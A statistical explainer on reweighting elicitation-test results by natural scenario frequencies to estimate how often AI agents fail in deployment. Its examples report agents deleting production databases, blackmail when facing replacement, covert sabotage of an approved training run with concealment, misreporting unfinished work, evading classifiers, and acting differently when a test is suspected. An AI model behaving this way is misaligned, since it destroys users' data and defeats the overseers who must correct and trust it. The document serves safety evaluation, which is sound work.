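# Reweighting Agent Safety Tests to Estimate How Often Rare Failures Occur in Deployment

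## Why the failure rate in an elicitation test is not the deployment rate

Reweighting is a statistical method for estimating how often an AI agent will fail in ordinary use, based on a test designed to make failure unusually likely. It weights each test run by how common its situation is in real use, divided by how common it was in the test. The general technique, called importance sampling, has long been used in finance and manufacturing. AI safety testing needs it because the failures that matter most are rare. Testers look for situations that make these failures more likely, so the failure rate they measure applies to those hand-picked situations rather than to ordinary use.

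An AI agent is a system that plans its own steps, uses tools and carries a task through to the end, a definition close to the one in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). It is usually a language model run in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. A coding agent does this on a programmer's files, so its mistakes are actions, not just bad text. In July 2025, an agent from the company Replit deleted a live company database during a code freeze, a period when nobody should change live systems (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026, an agent at the software firm PocketOS ran into a credential mismatch in a staging environment, the copy of a system that programmers use for trials. According to SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production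 database in seconds*, it then used an access token with very broad permissions to delete the production database, which customers depend on, along with the backups.

Incidents like these prove that the failure happens, but they don't give its rate, because the reports don't include a count of the sessions in which an agent had the same permissions, met the same obstacle and did no harm.

### What it costs to wait for a rare event

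The obvious way to measure a failure rate is to draw sessions at random from ordinary use, run the agent on them and count the failures. If a failure has probability ε per run, it turns up on average once in 1/ε runs. The chance that n runs contain no failures is (1 − ε)^n, so a tester needs about 3/ε runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Measuring the rate takes many more runs, because the relative standard error is roughly 1/√(nε), and getting it down to 10% takes about a hundred failures, or 100/ε runs. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare-event estimation, gives the same arithmetic for a probability of 1 in 100,000, which requires on the order of ten million runs.

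*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with self-driving cars. If one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles, the manufacturer must test-drive the car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that it is worth releasing. The researchers met the same problem in simulation, where an agent controlling a humanoid body fell about once in 110,000 episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, they would have needed more than 300,000 episodes, which is more than they had used to train the agent. When they compared 50 versions of the agent by plain sampling, 36 never fell, so the test could not rank them.

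Rates in that region are realistic for language-model agents too. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, monitored internal use of its model Opus 5 and caught occasional attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. These attempts made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs of the model). The rarest failures might not appear even once in billions of samples, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. Such failures still matter because, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times when a billion people are running agents.

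### How testers make the event common

Testers therefore build elicitation tests, which consist largely of scenarios they chose because they are likely to provoke the behaviour. A scenario here means everything in place before the agent acts: the task, permissions, tools, files, messages and obstacles.

Anthropic's well-known 2025 study of agentic misalignment tested whether models would turn against the organisation they work for. The researchers gave a model control of a fictional company's email. From the messages it could learn that an executive planned to replace it that day and that the same executive was having an affair. The researchers also ruled out other ways to prevent the replacement. Colleagues had already tried and failed to change the executive's mind, and the chief executive and the board were out of reach. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. In the control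 condition, with no threat to the model and no conflict over goals, the researchers saw no such behaviour, and at the time they knew of no case in real use. The 96% is good evidence that the model will resort to blackmail in some situations, but estimating a deployment rate from it also requires knowing how often agents encounter situations like this one.

The follow-up by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, also uses scenarios designed to elicit failures. In one, a research agent objects to a training run that its team has approved. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those 19. The researchers advise caution about the rates because they found the scenario by searching and adjusting it against a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026),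 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call the prompts in many current tests a "deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs".

The distortion matters because agents fail at very different rates in different situations. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave the agent Claude Code pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in a block of text stating what the user had authorised. The agent overstepped its authority in 0.0% of runs with the block and 17.1% without it. (Overstepping includes deletions and less serious acts, such as reading sensitive files.) Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, kept the tasks fixed and added everyday hazards, such as an email from an acquaintance contradicting the user, or a failed command that may or may not have taken effect. With all four hazards present,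 61.4% of runs were flagged because the agent reported success on an unfinished task or claimed an action it never took, up from 27.4%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that even innocent rephrasings of a request shift the probability of a harmful output by several orders of magnitude.

The selection can be subtle. Qu and colleagues admitted a scenario to their benchmark only if a scripted reckless agent set off more traps in it than a scripted cautious one. This is sensible for comparing agents, since a scenario in which every agent behaves well doesn't help distinguish them. But it also removes the uneventful sessions that probably make up most of a coding agent's work, and a deployment rate has to include those sessions.

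### A worked example

A hypothetical company wants to know how often its coding agent destroys data without authorisation. This is the event, and the company uses a fixed grading rule to decide whether it occurred in a run. The company sorts its scenarios into three classes, called strata, and looks up the fraction of real sessions that falls into each, which is the stratum's natural share, W_h. It then runs 1,000 tests and puts most of them where it expects failures.

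| Stratum | Natural share of sessions (W_h) | Test runs | Events | Events per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Routine work | 94.9% | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| 2. Work with write access to production data | 5% | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| 3. Write access to production data, and a blocked task | 0.1% | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| All | 100% | 1,000 | 103 | 10.3% |

Stratum 3 is the PocketOS situation, in which the agent cannot finish the job in the normal way and has the means to do something drastic. It accounts for one in a thousand sessions in deployment but half of the test.

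The raw test rate, events divided by runs, is 10.3%. Weighting the same 1,000 runs by the natural shares gives about 0.07%, assuming the true failure rate in stratum 1 is zero, as observed. Over 10,000 sessions, that would mean about 7 incidents of destroyed data, compared with 1,030 at the raw rate.

The 10.3% depends partly on how the company divided its runs among the strata, which has no effect on the agent or the risk to customers. Suppose the agent's failure rates in the three strata are exactly those in the last column. The company would expect a raw rate of 18.1% with 900 runs in stratum 3 and 100 in stratum 2, but 2.1% with 800 runs of routine work and 100 in each of the other strata.

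The company was still right to design the test this way. If the true rate is 0.07%, 1,000 plain runs would produce 0.7 events on average, with an almost even chance of producing none. Only about one of those runs would fall in stratum 3, so the company would have learned very little about blocked tasks, where its agent fails most often.

### The weighting identity

Five quantities are enough to say exactly what separates the two rates.

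- p(x), the natural distribution, is how often scenario x occurs in the deployment whose failure rate the tester wants.
- q(x), the test distribution, is how often the tester drew scenario x for the test. An upweighted scenario is one that the tester made more common in the test than it is in use, because it is likely to provoke the event.
- f(x), the conditional rate, is the probability of the event given scenario x. It is a probability because a language model picks its words partly at random, so the same agent may behave well in one run of a scenario and badly in the next. For a whole stratum h, the symbol is f_h.
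- μ, the deployment rate, is the target: the average of f(x) over the natural distribution.
- w(x), the weight, is p(x) divided by q(x). Other names for it are the likelihood ratio and the importance weight. A kind of scenario that makes up 0.1% of use and 50% of the test has a weight of 0.002.

The deployment rate is a sum over scenarios, each counted as often as it occurs in use. Multiplying and dividing every term by q(x) changes nothing, and it turns the sum into an average over the test:

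μ = Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · f(x) = Σ q(x) w(x) f(x)

The average of f under p equals the average of w·f under q. Uesato and colleagues used this identity to estimate an agent's failure rate. The identity holds as long as q(x) is above zero for every scenario that occurs in use and can produce the event. It is exact, but any particular test is a finite sample from q, so its estimate will differ somewhat from the true average.

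The raw test rate, apart from chance, is the average of f under q with the weights left out. If the test covers everything that occurs in use, the weights themselves average to 1 over the test, and the gap between the two rates is a covariance:

μ − (average of f under q) = Cov(w, f), taken over the test distribution

Testers in an elicitation test usually oversample the scenarios where the agent is most likely to fail, so those scenarios have low weights. The covariance between weight and conditional failure rate is then negative, and the raw failure rate is higher than the deployment rate. The raw rate can also be too low. This happens when testers concentrate their runs on scenarios that look dangerous but that the agent handles well, while its real failures occur in ordinary work that they sampled thinly. The raw rate is therefore not a safe upper limit on the deployment rate.

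### Three conditions

The identity is elementary algebra. Whether a weighted estimate means anything depends on three conditions, which the test runs alone cannot establish.

1. The tester knows p and q. Knowing p takes data on real use: if blocked tasks with production access make up 0.2% of sessions and not 0.1%, the contribution of stratum 3 to the estimate doubles. Knowing q takes a test in which somebody fixed the chance of drawing each scenario. The Alignment Research Center suggests viewing even a red team, a group that hunts for failures by hand, as a process that produces inputs with certain probabilities. That is a helpful way to think, but a team that keeps rewriting a scenario until the model misbehaves usually cannot say what those probabilities were.

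2. The test covers what occurs in use. If some kind of session never had a chance of entering the test, its failures add nothing to the estimate, and no weight on the other runs will bring them back. Statisticians call this a support mismatch. The term also covers the reverse case, test scenarios that never occur in use. Those have a weight of zero.

3. The agent acts in the test as it would in use. The same f(x) stands on both sides of the identity, so if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, the weights will faithfully convert the wrong conditional rates into a wrong deployment rate. Anthropic's 2025 study included an experiment in which Claude first had to judge whether its situation was real. It misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test, which would make a test-based estimate too low. The evidence from Lynch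 and colleagues is less clear. Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced a suspicion that it was in a test in 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario. It sabotaged covertly in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, and with so few runs the difference could easily be chance.

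## Choosing the target rate and drawing scenarios with known probabilities

The deployment rate is an average over real use, so before drawing any scenarios, a tester has to specify the product and its traffic, the time period, and the unit (a session, turn, tool call or user).

### What the rate counts

Williams and colleagues show how much the choice of traffic can limit what a result covers. They take real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. The conversations come only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, temporary chats, API traffic and traffic from the coding agent Codex. They also excluded conversations with file attachments, which their software could not handle. They note that their rates are therefore most representative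 of the remaining ChatGPT traffic. In the worked example, a similar filter would make strata 2 and 3 look rarer than they are if the customers with production databases are also the ones who forbid the company to read their logs.

The period matters because people's use of a product changes over time. A long window covers more kinds of session and averages out seasonal changes, but the last few weeks are probably more similar to the coming weeks. Williams and colleagues chose a long window and later suspected that a short, recent one would have been better. Misbehaviour rates varied more during one model's deployment than from one deployment to the next, as measured by the median across categories. OpenAI was also changing the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) over the same months, so some of that variation may not be due to users.

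A tester can choose the wrong unit for the failure rate by accident, because the sampling method determines the unit. Williams and colleagues draw user turns uniformly, which gives a rate per turn. A session with 40 turns is then 40 times as likely to enter the test as a session with one. Long sessions may well be the ones where something has gone wrong, so a tester who wants a rate per session should draw sessions. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) do this in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, where each observation is a whole agent session. They ask how many sessions a developer must test before a new kind of failure becomes unlikely.

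The company's estimate of 0.07% per session is easy to convert to some other units. If a session averages 50 tool calls and contains at most one event, the rate is 0.0014% per call. A customer who runs 200 sessions a year should expect 0.14 incidents a year. The share of customers who have at least one incident in a year is harder to calculate because it depends on how incidents cluster among customers. It is about 13% if every customer runs the same risk, but at most 5% if all the risk falls on one customer in twenty. A test that records only sessions can't show which case is true.

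If nobody chooses a target, the estimated failure rate applies to the test's own mix of prompts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) averages a model's failure rate over 90 prompts, counting each equally, and multiplies the result by the number of queries to forecast incidents in deployment. The forecast is right if each prompt makes up one ninetieth of deployment traffic, or if the real traffic happens to have the same average failure rate.

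### When two failure rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) addresses a closely related problem. Red teams often report an attack success rate, the fraction of harmful requests for which they got a model to comply, and readers compare these rates across models and methods. The paper treats each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability and sets two conditions for comparing rates. The underlying probabilities must be worth comparing ("conceptual coherence"), and each test must measure the probability it is meant to estimate ("measurement validity"). To define that probability, a tester has to specify what counts as success, the conditions of the attack, and a distribution over the attacker's goals, which has the same role as p(x) here.

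Published comparisons often fail the first condition. In one that the researchers examine, a jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's safety training) scored 89%, while an older one scored 31%. The new method had 392 tries at each request and was scored on the most promising response, while the older one had a single try. If each try has a 1% chance of working, 392 tries will produce at least one success 98% of the time. The researchers then gave a small Llama 2 model harmful requests without a jailbreak, and at least one of 50 tries succeeded for 83% of the requests.

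The same mistake is possible when reweighting an agent test. The conditional rate f(x) is defined for a single run. If a suite marks a scenario as failed when the agent misbehaved in any of 20 runs, it measures a different quantity, and weighting the results by natural frequency will not turn them into a deployment rate.

The second condition covers grading. If the true rate is r, the expected measured rate is

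(true positive rate) × r + (false positive rate) × (1 − r)

In the researchers' example, two systems each misbehave 50% of the time and the grader is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the grader makes a different mix of false alarms and misses on each. For rare events, the second term can exceed the first. Suppose the company's grader wrongly flags one routine session in 1,000. Routine work is 94.9% of use, so those false alarms add about 0.095 percentage points to the estimated deployment rate, more than the entire 0.07%. The grading rule is part of the definition of the target rate, and a tester should check it most carefully on uneventful sessions.

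### Where p(x) comes from

Recent logs of the product itself are the best source because they come from its actual users and contain the obstacles those users meet. But an earlier model helped produce them, before anyone had the new one. Williams and colleagues estimate that for ChatGPT, if their test environment had matched production perfectly, reusing old conversations would have put each category's rate off by at most a factor of about 2.5. They warn against assuming the error will be this small when a new model gains new capabilities. For example, logs of an agent that could not access production databases can't show how often people will let its successor access them.

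A tester who works with strata needs only the natural share of each stratum, not the probability of every session. Estimating a share of 0.1% to within about 10% of its value takes around 100 sessions from that stratum, which means logging about 100,000 sessions. Someone has to sort these sessions into strata, but this doesn't require running the agent on them.

Outsiders rarely have logs, but they can use public collections. WildChat holds conversations from 2023 and 2024, when its creators offered free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish. Williams and colleagues found it a weaker but still informative stand-in for their own traffic. SWE-Chat holds real coding-agent sessions from public GitHub repositories, with transcripts and tool calls. Li and colleagues used about 5,000 of its sessions and treated the collection as the whole deployment, so they knew the right answer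 and could check their method against it. That is a sound use of public data, but assuming that a rate from SWE-Chat applies to a company's private work is riskier, since people who publish their code may seldom give an agent write access to a live customer database.

The remaining option is to write a generator, a program that produces scenarios at random, so that the tester specifies p(x) and knows it exactly. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, built one called RareTrap, which turns random numbers into prompts using a second language model's vocabulary. They say its probabilities are "controlled reference measures, not [...] estimates of deployment prevalence". Changing the second model changes both the prompts and their probabilities. Failure rates from a generator can be used to rank two agents under the same scenario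 distribution or to check whether a fix worked. They can be treated as deployment rates only if someone shows that the generator resembles real use.

Engineers at the bank Nubank use simulated customers to find faults before real customers encounter them. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), the simulations caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. The bank still bases its deployment decisions on live results.

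### Draws with a known q(x)

The test distribution is easier to know than the natural one, since the tester controls it. With strata, the tester fixes the number of runs n_h for each stratum and draws sessions at random from the logged sessions in it. With n runs in total, this gives

q(x) = (n_h / n) · p(x) / W_h, so w(x) = W_h / (n_h / n)

The unknown p(x) cancels, so every session in a stratum has the same weight. A generator works just as well, because the tester knows both its normal probability of blocking a task and the higher probability used for the test.

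The tester may change q partway through in response to earlier results. Li and colleagues allow this in their method, as long as the ratio of natural to test probability is known at every draw and stays below a fixed limit.

An engineer who writes 50 alarming scenarios by hand has not drawn them from a distribution, so there is no known probability to divide by. Searching until something fails is worse, because a scenario enters the suite only if the agent fails on it. Suppose a team writes 1,000 variants of a blocked task, and the agent fails on each of them 1% of the time. The team runs every variant once and keeps the ones that fail. About ten enter the suite, with a recorded failure rate of 100%. Rerunning those ten many times would bring the measured rate back down to about 1%, but the team still would not know how common such scenarios are in deployment or how likely it was to think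 of them.

Collections of old failures also become outdated. Uesato and colleagues reran the scenarios in which their agents had failed during training. One of the humanoid agents no longer fell in any of these scenarios, although it still fell in others.

A hand-built suite is still useful for finding failures. The team looks for what the failures have in common and turns it into a rule that anyone can apply to a session before the agent acts, such as "the agent can write to production data and its normal route is blocked". It counts the logged sessions that meet the rule to get the natural share of that class. Then it draws fresh sessions at random from the class and runs the agent on them. Only these fresh runs enter the estimate. In the worked example, stratum 3 could have started with an engineer who read about PocketOS and tried to reproduce the failure.

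### How many runs each stratum should get

The stratified estimate weights each stratum's failure rate by its natural share, so its variance is

Σ W_h² f_h (1 − f_h) / n_h

For a fixed total number of runs, this is smallest when n_h is proportional to W_h × √(f_h(1 − f_h)), the stratum's natural share times the standard deviation of a single run's outcome. Statisticians call this rule Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who worked it out for surveys in 1934.

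The rule depends on the failure rates, which the test is meant to estimate, so the tester starts with guesses. For example, the company might guess 0.01% for routine work, 1% for work with write access to production data, and 20% for blocked tasks with that access.

| Stratum | Natural share (W_h) | Guessed rate (f_h) | Standard deviation | Share × standard deviation | Runs out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
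| 1. Routine work | 94.9% | 0.01% | 0.010 | 0.00949 | 638 |
| 2. Write access to production data | 5% | 1% | 0.099 | 0.00497 | 335 |
| 3. Write access, and a blocked task | 0.1% | 20% | 0.400 | 0.00040 | 27 |

The company's test used 200, 300 and 500 runs in strata 1, 2 and 3. The rule moves almost all the runs out of stratum 3, because that stratum has a weight of only 0.001 in the average, so even a large error in its failure rate hardly changes the estimate. If the guesses are right, the true rate is about 8 incidents per 10,000 sessions, and the standard error of the estimate, in the same units, is 4.7 under the rule, 7.3 under the company's split and 8.9 under plain random sampling. Even the smallest of these is more than half the true rate. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the rate would take about 35,000 runs under the rule and roughly 126,000 under plain random sampling.

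The split depends heavily on the guess for routine work. If that guess were 0.001% instead of 0.01%, the runs would divide 358, 594 and 48. If it were zero, the rule would give routine work no runs, and the company would never discover that the guess was wrong. It is safer to guess high for the largest stratum.

The rule also leaves the company with fewer failures to study. It should expect about 9 in 1,000 runs, compared with 103 in its original test. Engineers who want to study how the agent goes wrong on blocked tasks will prefer the original test. A company that wants to both estimate the failure rate and study the failures could reasonably add more runs in stratum 3 than the estimate needs.

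### When every scenario has its own failure rate

Strata treat all the scenarios in a class alike. If the tester can predict a failure rate for each scenario separately, the matching rule is to draw scenarios with

q(x) proportional to p(x) · √f(x)

The square root comes from the randomness of the agent. A run contributes w(x) to the estimate if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so the average squared contribution is Σ q(x) w(x)² f(x), which equals Σ p(x)² f(x) / q(x). The mean is μ for any q, so minimizing this sum minimizes the variance, and the q above does that. This is Neyman's rule again in a slightly different form, since √(f(1 − f)) is nearly √f when failures are rare. A scenario with 100 times the failure rate of another has about 10 times its standard deviation, so it should get 10 times as many runs relative to its natural frequency.

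If the scenario fully determined the agent's behaviour, f(x) would always be 0 or 1 and the square root would make no difference. The best test would then contain only failing scenarios, in their natural proportions. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, calls this choice perfect but unattainable, because it requires already knowing the answer. If the agent's behaviour varies between runs of the same scenario, drawing in proportion to p(x) · f(x) would leave too few runs in the scenarios that fail only occasionally, and a failure in one of them would carry a very large weight.

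In 2018, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind proved the square-root rule for this setting and tried it on two agents that had learned by trial and error in simulation. The first agent drove a car, with the track's shape as the scenario and hitting a wall as the event. The second was the humanoid agent, with its starting pose as the scenario and a fall as the event.

The researchers needed a predictor of f(x), but the finished agents produced too few failures to train one on. They instead used data already collected during training, when weaker versions of the same agents had failed far more often. They discarded data from the earliest stage, when the agents were least capable, and trained a neural network on the rest to predict failure from the scenario and the stage of training.

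The program drew scenarios from p and kept each with probability √f̂(x), where f̂ is the predicted failure rate. It ran the agent only on the scenarios it kept and weighted each failure by Z/√f̂(x), where Z is the average of √f̂ over natural scenarios. Finding Z takes many scenarios but no agent runs, so the scheme is worthwhile when generating a scenario takes much less time or compute than running the agent.

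The researchers counted the runs each method needed to come within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time. They had established the true rates with 5 million plain runs for driving and 20 million for the humanoid.

| Agent | Runs with the failure predictor | Plain random runs | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 750 | 11,000 | 14-fold |
| Humanoid | 15,000 | 510,000 | 34-fold |

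The predictor must correctly identify which scenarios are more dangerous than others, but it can be wrong about how often the finished agent fails. If it overstates every scenario's rate by the same factor, the factor cancels between Z and √f̂(x). The method therefore relies on the weaker agents failing in similar ways to the finished one. If the finished agent has a new kind of failure, the predictor may give those scenarios a low rate. The estimate is still unbiased as long as f̂ stays above zero, but in a test of practical size it will often be too low. Uesato and colleagues limited this risk in the humanoid test by using a predictor that gives higher failure rates to unfamiliar scenarios. They also suggest running plain sampling alongside, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

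We don't yet know whether language-model agents satisfy this assumption. An earlier checkpoint or a smaller model could serve as the weaker agent, and it would probably share many failures with the target agent. But some failures first appear in a new model. Williams and colleagues describe one that appeared with GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. A predictor trained on earlier models' failures would have had few examples of this behavior to learn from.

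### Mixing in natural scenarios

There is a cheap protection against a poor predictor or a bad guess. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed drawing a fraction α of the test from the natural distribution and the rest from whatever q the tester prefers. The weight becomes

w(x) = p(x) / [α p(x) + (1 − α) q(x)] ≤ 1/α

With α = 0.1, no run can have a weight above 10. Suppose a kind of session makes up 1% of use, but the predictor rates its risk so low that it makes up only 0.001% of draws from q. Without mixing, its weight is 1,000. A test of 1,000 runs would probably include no such session, so the estimate would miss its failures. If one did appear and failed, it alone would put the estimate at 100% or more. With a tenth of the runs drawn from the natural distribution, the tester should see about one such session, and a failure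 in it would add one percentage point to the estimate.

The mixture also limits how much a poor q can increase the variance. *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) shows that, for a rare event, the variance is at most about 1/α times that of plain sampling. The mixture loses some efficiency when q is already good, but Hesterberg's figures suggest that the loss is small. When he estimated a probability of 1% from 40 draws, the mean squared error, in squared percentage points, was 2.475 for plain sampling and 0.068 for a well-chosen q. Mixing in 10% natural draws raised the latter to 0.075, and mixing in 50% raised it to 0.13. He generally uses a fraction of natural draws between 0.1 and 0.5, with higher values for harder problems.

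Natural draws are especially useful when an automated search has chosen q. Owen gives an example with two equally likely ways to fail, in which a popular adaptive method concentrates on one of them and reports about half the true probability. He recommends giving each known way of failing its own component in the mixture. The natural component then gives some protection against failures nobody has thought of.

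A stratified test with a fair number of runs in every stratum already has this protection. With runs split 638, 335 and 27, the largest weight is about 1.5.

### How the designs compare on code models

In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) compared 13 ways of choosing test cases, including designs of this kind, on 17 language models for code. The models were tested on detecting duplicated code, security flaws or signs of poor maintainability. Most of the designs used a score, such as the model's lack of confidence, to predict where it would be wrong. The researchers used each design to choose 200 cases, then estimated the model's accuracy on the full set from those cases.

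The best two designs divided the cases into strata that spanned the whole range of the score and sampled at random within each. On the maintainability task, one of them had a typical error of 2.1 to 3.0 percentage points, depending on the score, against 3.4 for plain random sampling. Several designs that gave high-scoring cases a greater chance of selection did far worse than plain sampling. One of these, pivotal sampling, was off by 22 to 26 points. A likely reason is that the score is not a failure rate, so the model can be wrong on cases that score close to zero, and those cases have enormous weights.

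On duplicated code, the design that used Neyman allocation had an error of 1.9 points with the best score and 5.7 with the worst, compared with 2.5 for plain sampling. Allocating runs by predicted failure can therefore be less accurate than plain sampling if the predictions are poor.

The designs that found the most failures did not measure accuracy best. On duplicated code, a design called RHC-Sampling found between 71 and 97 wrong answers in 200 cases, compared with 41 for plain sampling, but its accuracy estimates were off by 8.5 to 11.3 points. The two best estimators found about as many failures as plain sampling.

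These models gave one answer per case and were wrong between 1% and 58% of the time, so the study is only indirect evidence about agents that fail once in a thousand sessions. Plain sampling is hard to beat only when failures are common. But a misleading score is probably more dangerous when failures are rare, because a tester will see too few of them to notice that the score is wrong.

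## Reweighting by strata

Once the agent has run on the scenarios, a tester who used strata can estimate the deployment rate with a little arithmetic. The tester sorts the test runs and the real sessions into strata by the same rule, then divides events by runs in each stratum to estimate its conditional rate, f_h. Multiplying each rate by the stratum's natural share, W_h, and adding the products gives the stratified estimate:

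estimated μ = Σ W_h × (events in stratum h / n_h)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to compare disease rates in populations of different ages. *Standardisation of rates using logistic regression* applies it to a thyroid disorder, with age bands and sex as the strata.

The same rule must sort both test scenarios and deployment sessions into strata. Suppose the company's rule wrongly puts one routine session in 1,000 into stratum 3 (blocked tasks with write access to production data), raising that stratum's natural share from 0.1% to 0.195%. If the company draws its test scenarios from the sessions the rule put there, about half will be routine work, so the failure rate will drop from 20% to about 10% and the stratum will still contribute 0.02% to the estimate. If engineers instead pick only genuine blocked tasks for the test, the failure rate will stay at 20% and the contribution will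 almost double.

Grading errors also need correcting within each stratum, because a grader may be more reliable on some kinds of session than on others. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) writes a model's failure rate as the same weighted sum and estimates the grader's true and false positive rates separately in each stratum. In its experiments, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative.

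### The company's estimate

For the coding agent, the sum is 0.949 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0007, or 0.07%.

| Stratum | Events / runs | Contribution to the estimate | Effect of one more event | Upper limit on the contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Routine work | 0 / 200 | 0% | +0.47 points | 1.41% |
| 2. Write access to production data | 3 / 300 | 0.05% | +0.017 points | 0.13% |
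| 3. Write access, and a blocked task | 100 / 500 | 0.02% | +0.0002 points | 0.02% |

The last column is the natural share multiplied by the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with the runs (a one-sided 95% upper limit).

At the observed rates, the variance formula given earlier, Σ W_h² f_h (1 − f_h) / n_h, gives a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points. Nearly all of that error comes from stratum 2. Its three events account for more than 70% of the estimate, and the 100 events in stratum 3 account for the rest. The estimate would have been 0.053% with two events in stratum 2 and 0.12% with six. Three events in 300 runs are compatible with a true failure rate in stratum 2 from 0.2% to 2.9%.

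### What the zero in routine work hides

The standard error is much too small because routine work, where no failures were observed, adds nothing to it. The formula estimates variance from the observed failure rate, so when that rate is zero, the estimated variance is zero too. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), which tests language models on a reduced set of cases, also notes that the estimated variance can be zero even though the unsampled cases may differ from the sampled ones.

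An upper limit is more informative. Setting the chance of no events in n runs, (1 − f)^n, to 5% and solving for f gives the one-sided 95% limit, as in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is called the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators call for it when a side effect never appeared in a trial.

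For 200 clean runs, the limit is about 1.5%. Routine work makes up 94.9% of sessions, so it could add as much as 1.4 percentage points to the deployment rate, about twenty times the whole estimate. The company would need about 4,100 clean runs to lower that maximum to 0.07 percentage points, which would still be as large as the estimate.

Adding up the three limits in the table would overstate the uncertainty, since the true rates are unlikely to be at their limits in every stratum at once. Health statisticians face the same problem with death rates in small counties. Talih, Anderson and Parker (2022) compared four ways of handling it in *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals*. The most cautious, the Fay–Feuer method, computes the upper limit as if one more death had occurred in the age group where a death has the most weight. For the company, that means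 one more event in routine work, and the upper limit on the deployment rate is about 1.5%. The corresponding lower limit is 0.03%.

The upper limit depends heavily on the method. The Anderson–Rosenberg method, which doesn't give the extra event the largest weight, puts it at only 0.14%. But when Talih and colleagues tested several methods, all except Fay–Feuer sometimes produced intervals that were too narrow when deaths were few and the local age mix differed sharply from the standard one. The company's test is an extreme version of that situation, so 1.5% is the safer figure.

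Requiring a minimum number of events would not have caught the problem. When Talih and colleagues wrote, the US National Center for Health Statistics suppressed or flagged rates based on fewer than 20 deaths. The company's 103 events would easily meet that minimum, even though most of them hardly affect the estimate.

### Runs must resemble the sessions they stand for

Weighting corrects the mix of strata but not the mix of scenarios within each one. The test runs in a stratum must therefore be representative of its natural sessions, at least in failure rate. *On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample* (2018) states the same condition for surveys whose respondents were not chosen at random, that selection within each stratum must be unrelated to the answer.

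Suppose a tenth of the sessions in stratum 2 are database migrations, and the agent destroys data in 10% of those and in none of the others. A random sample of the stratum would show a failure rate of about 1%. If an engineer who knows that migrations are dangerous fills half the 300 runs with them, the company would expect 15 events instead of three. The stratum's contribution would rise from 0.05% to 0.25%, and the total would be 0.27%, almost four times too high, even though every natural share is correct.

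The estimate can also be too low. If the engineer leaves out migrations because they are slow to set up, the stratum shows no events and the total falls to 0.02%. The company can fix either problem by drawing sessions at random within the stratum, or by giving migrations a separate stratum with its own natural share.

### Coarse and fine strata

A standard argument for using many strata is that they should make estimates more precise, as Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) expect. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* measured the accuracy of image classifiers using ten strata, built from predictions of where the classifier would be right. Stratified sampling was about ten times as efficient as plain sampling on some tasks but no better on others. The gain is bigger when results within each stratum are more uniform.

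This gain is small when failures are rare. A stratum with a 1% failure rate is already almost uniform, and finer sorting seldom isolates the few failed runs that cause the remaining variation. If the company divided 1,000 runs among its three strata in proportion to their natural shares, the variance would be only about 6% lower than under plain sampling. A larger reduction would require dividing the runs in different proportions.

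Fine strata are still useful for two other reasons. They make it easier for the runs to resemble the sessions they stand for, as the migrations show. They can also separate out sessions where the failure cannot happen. Suppose four-fifths of routine sessions give the agent read-only access, and engineers have confirmed that it cannot get around the restriction. The company can set the failure rate for those sessions to zero without testing. The remaining routine sessions are only 19% of use, so the company would need about 810 clean runs, not 4,100, to bring the possible contribution of routine work down to 0.07%.

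Finer strata leave fewer runs in each. If the company split routine work into ten equal strata with 20 clean runs each, the upper limit in each would be 14%. That limit doesn't apply to routine work as a whole, because 200 clean runs would be almost impossible at a 14% failure rate. As long as the runs match the natural proportions within routine work, the company can pool them and keep the 1.5% limit.

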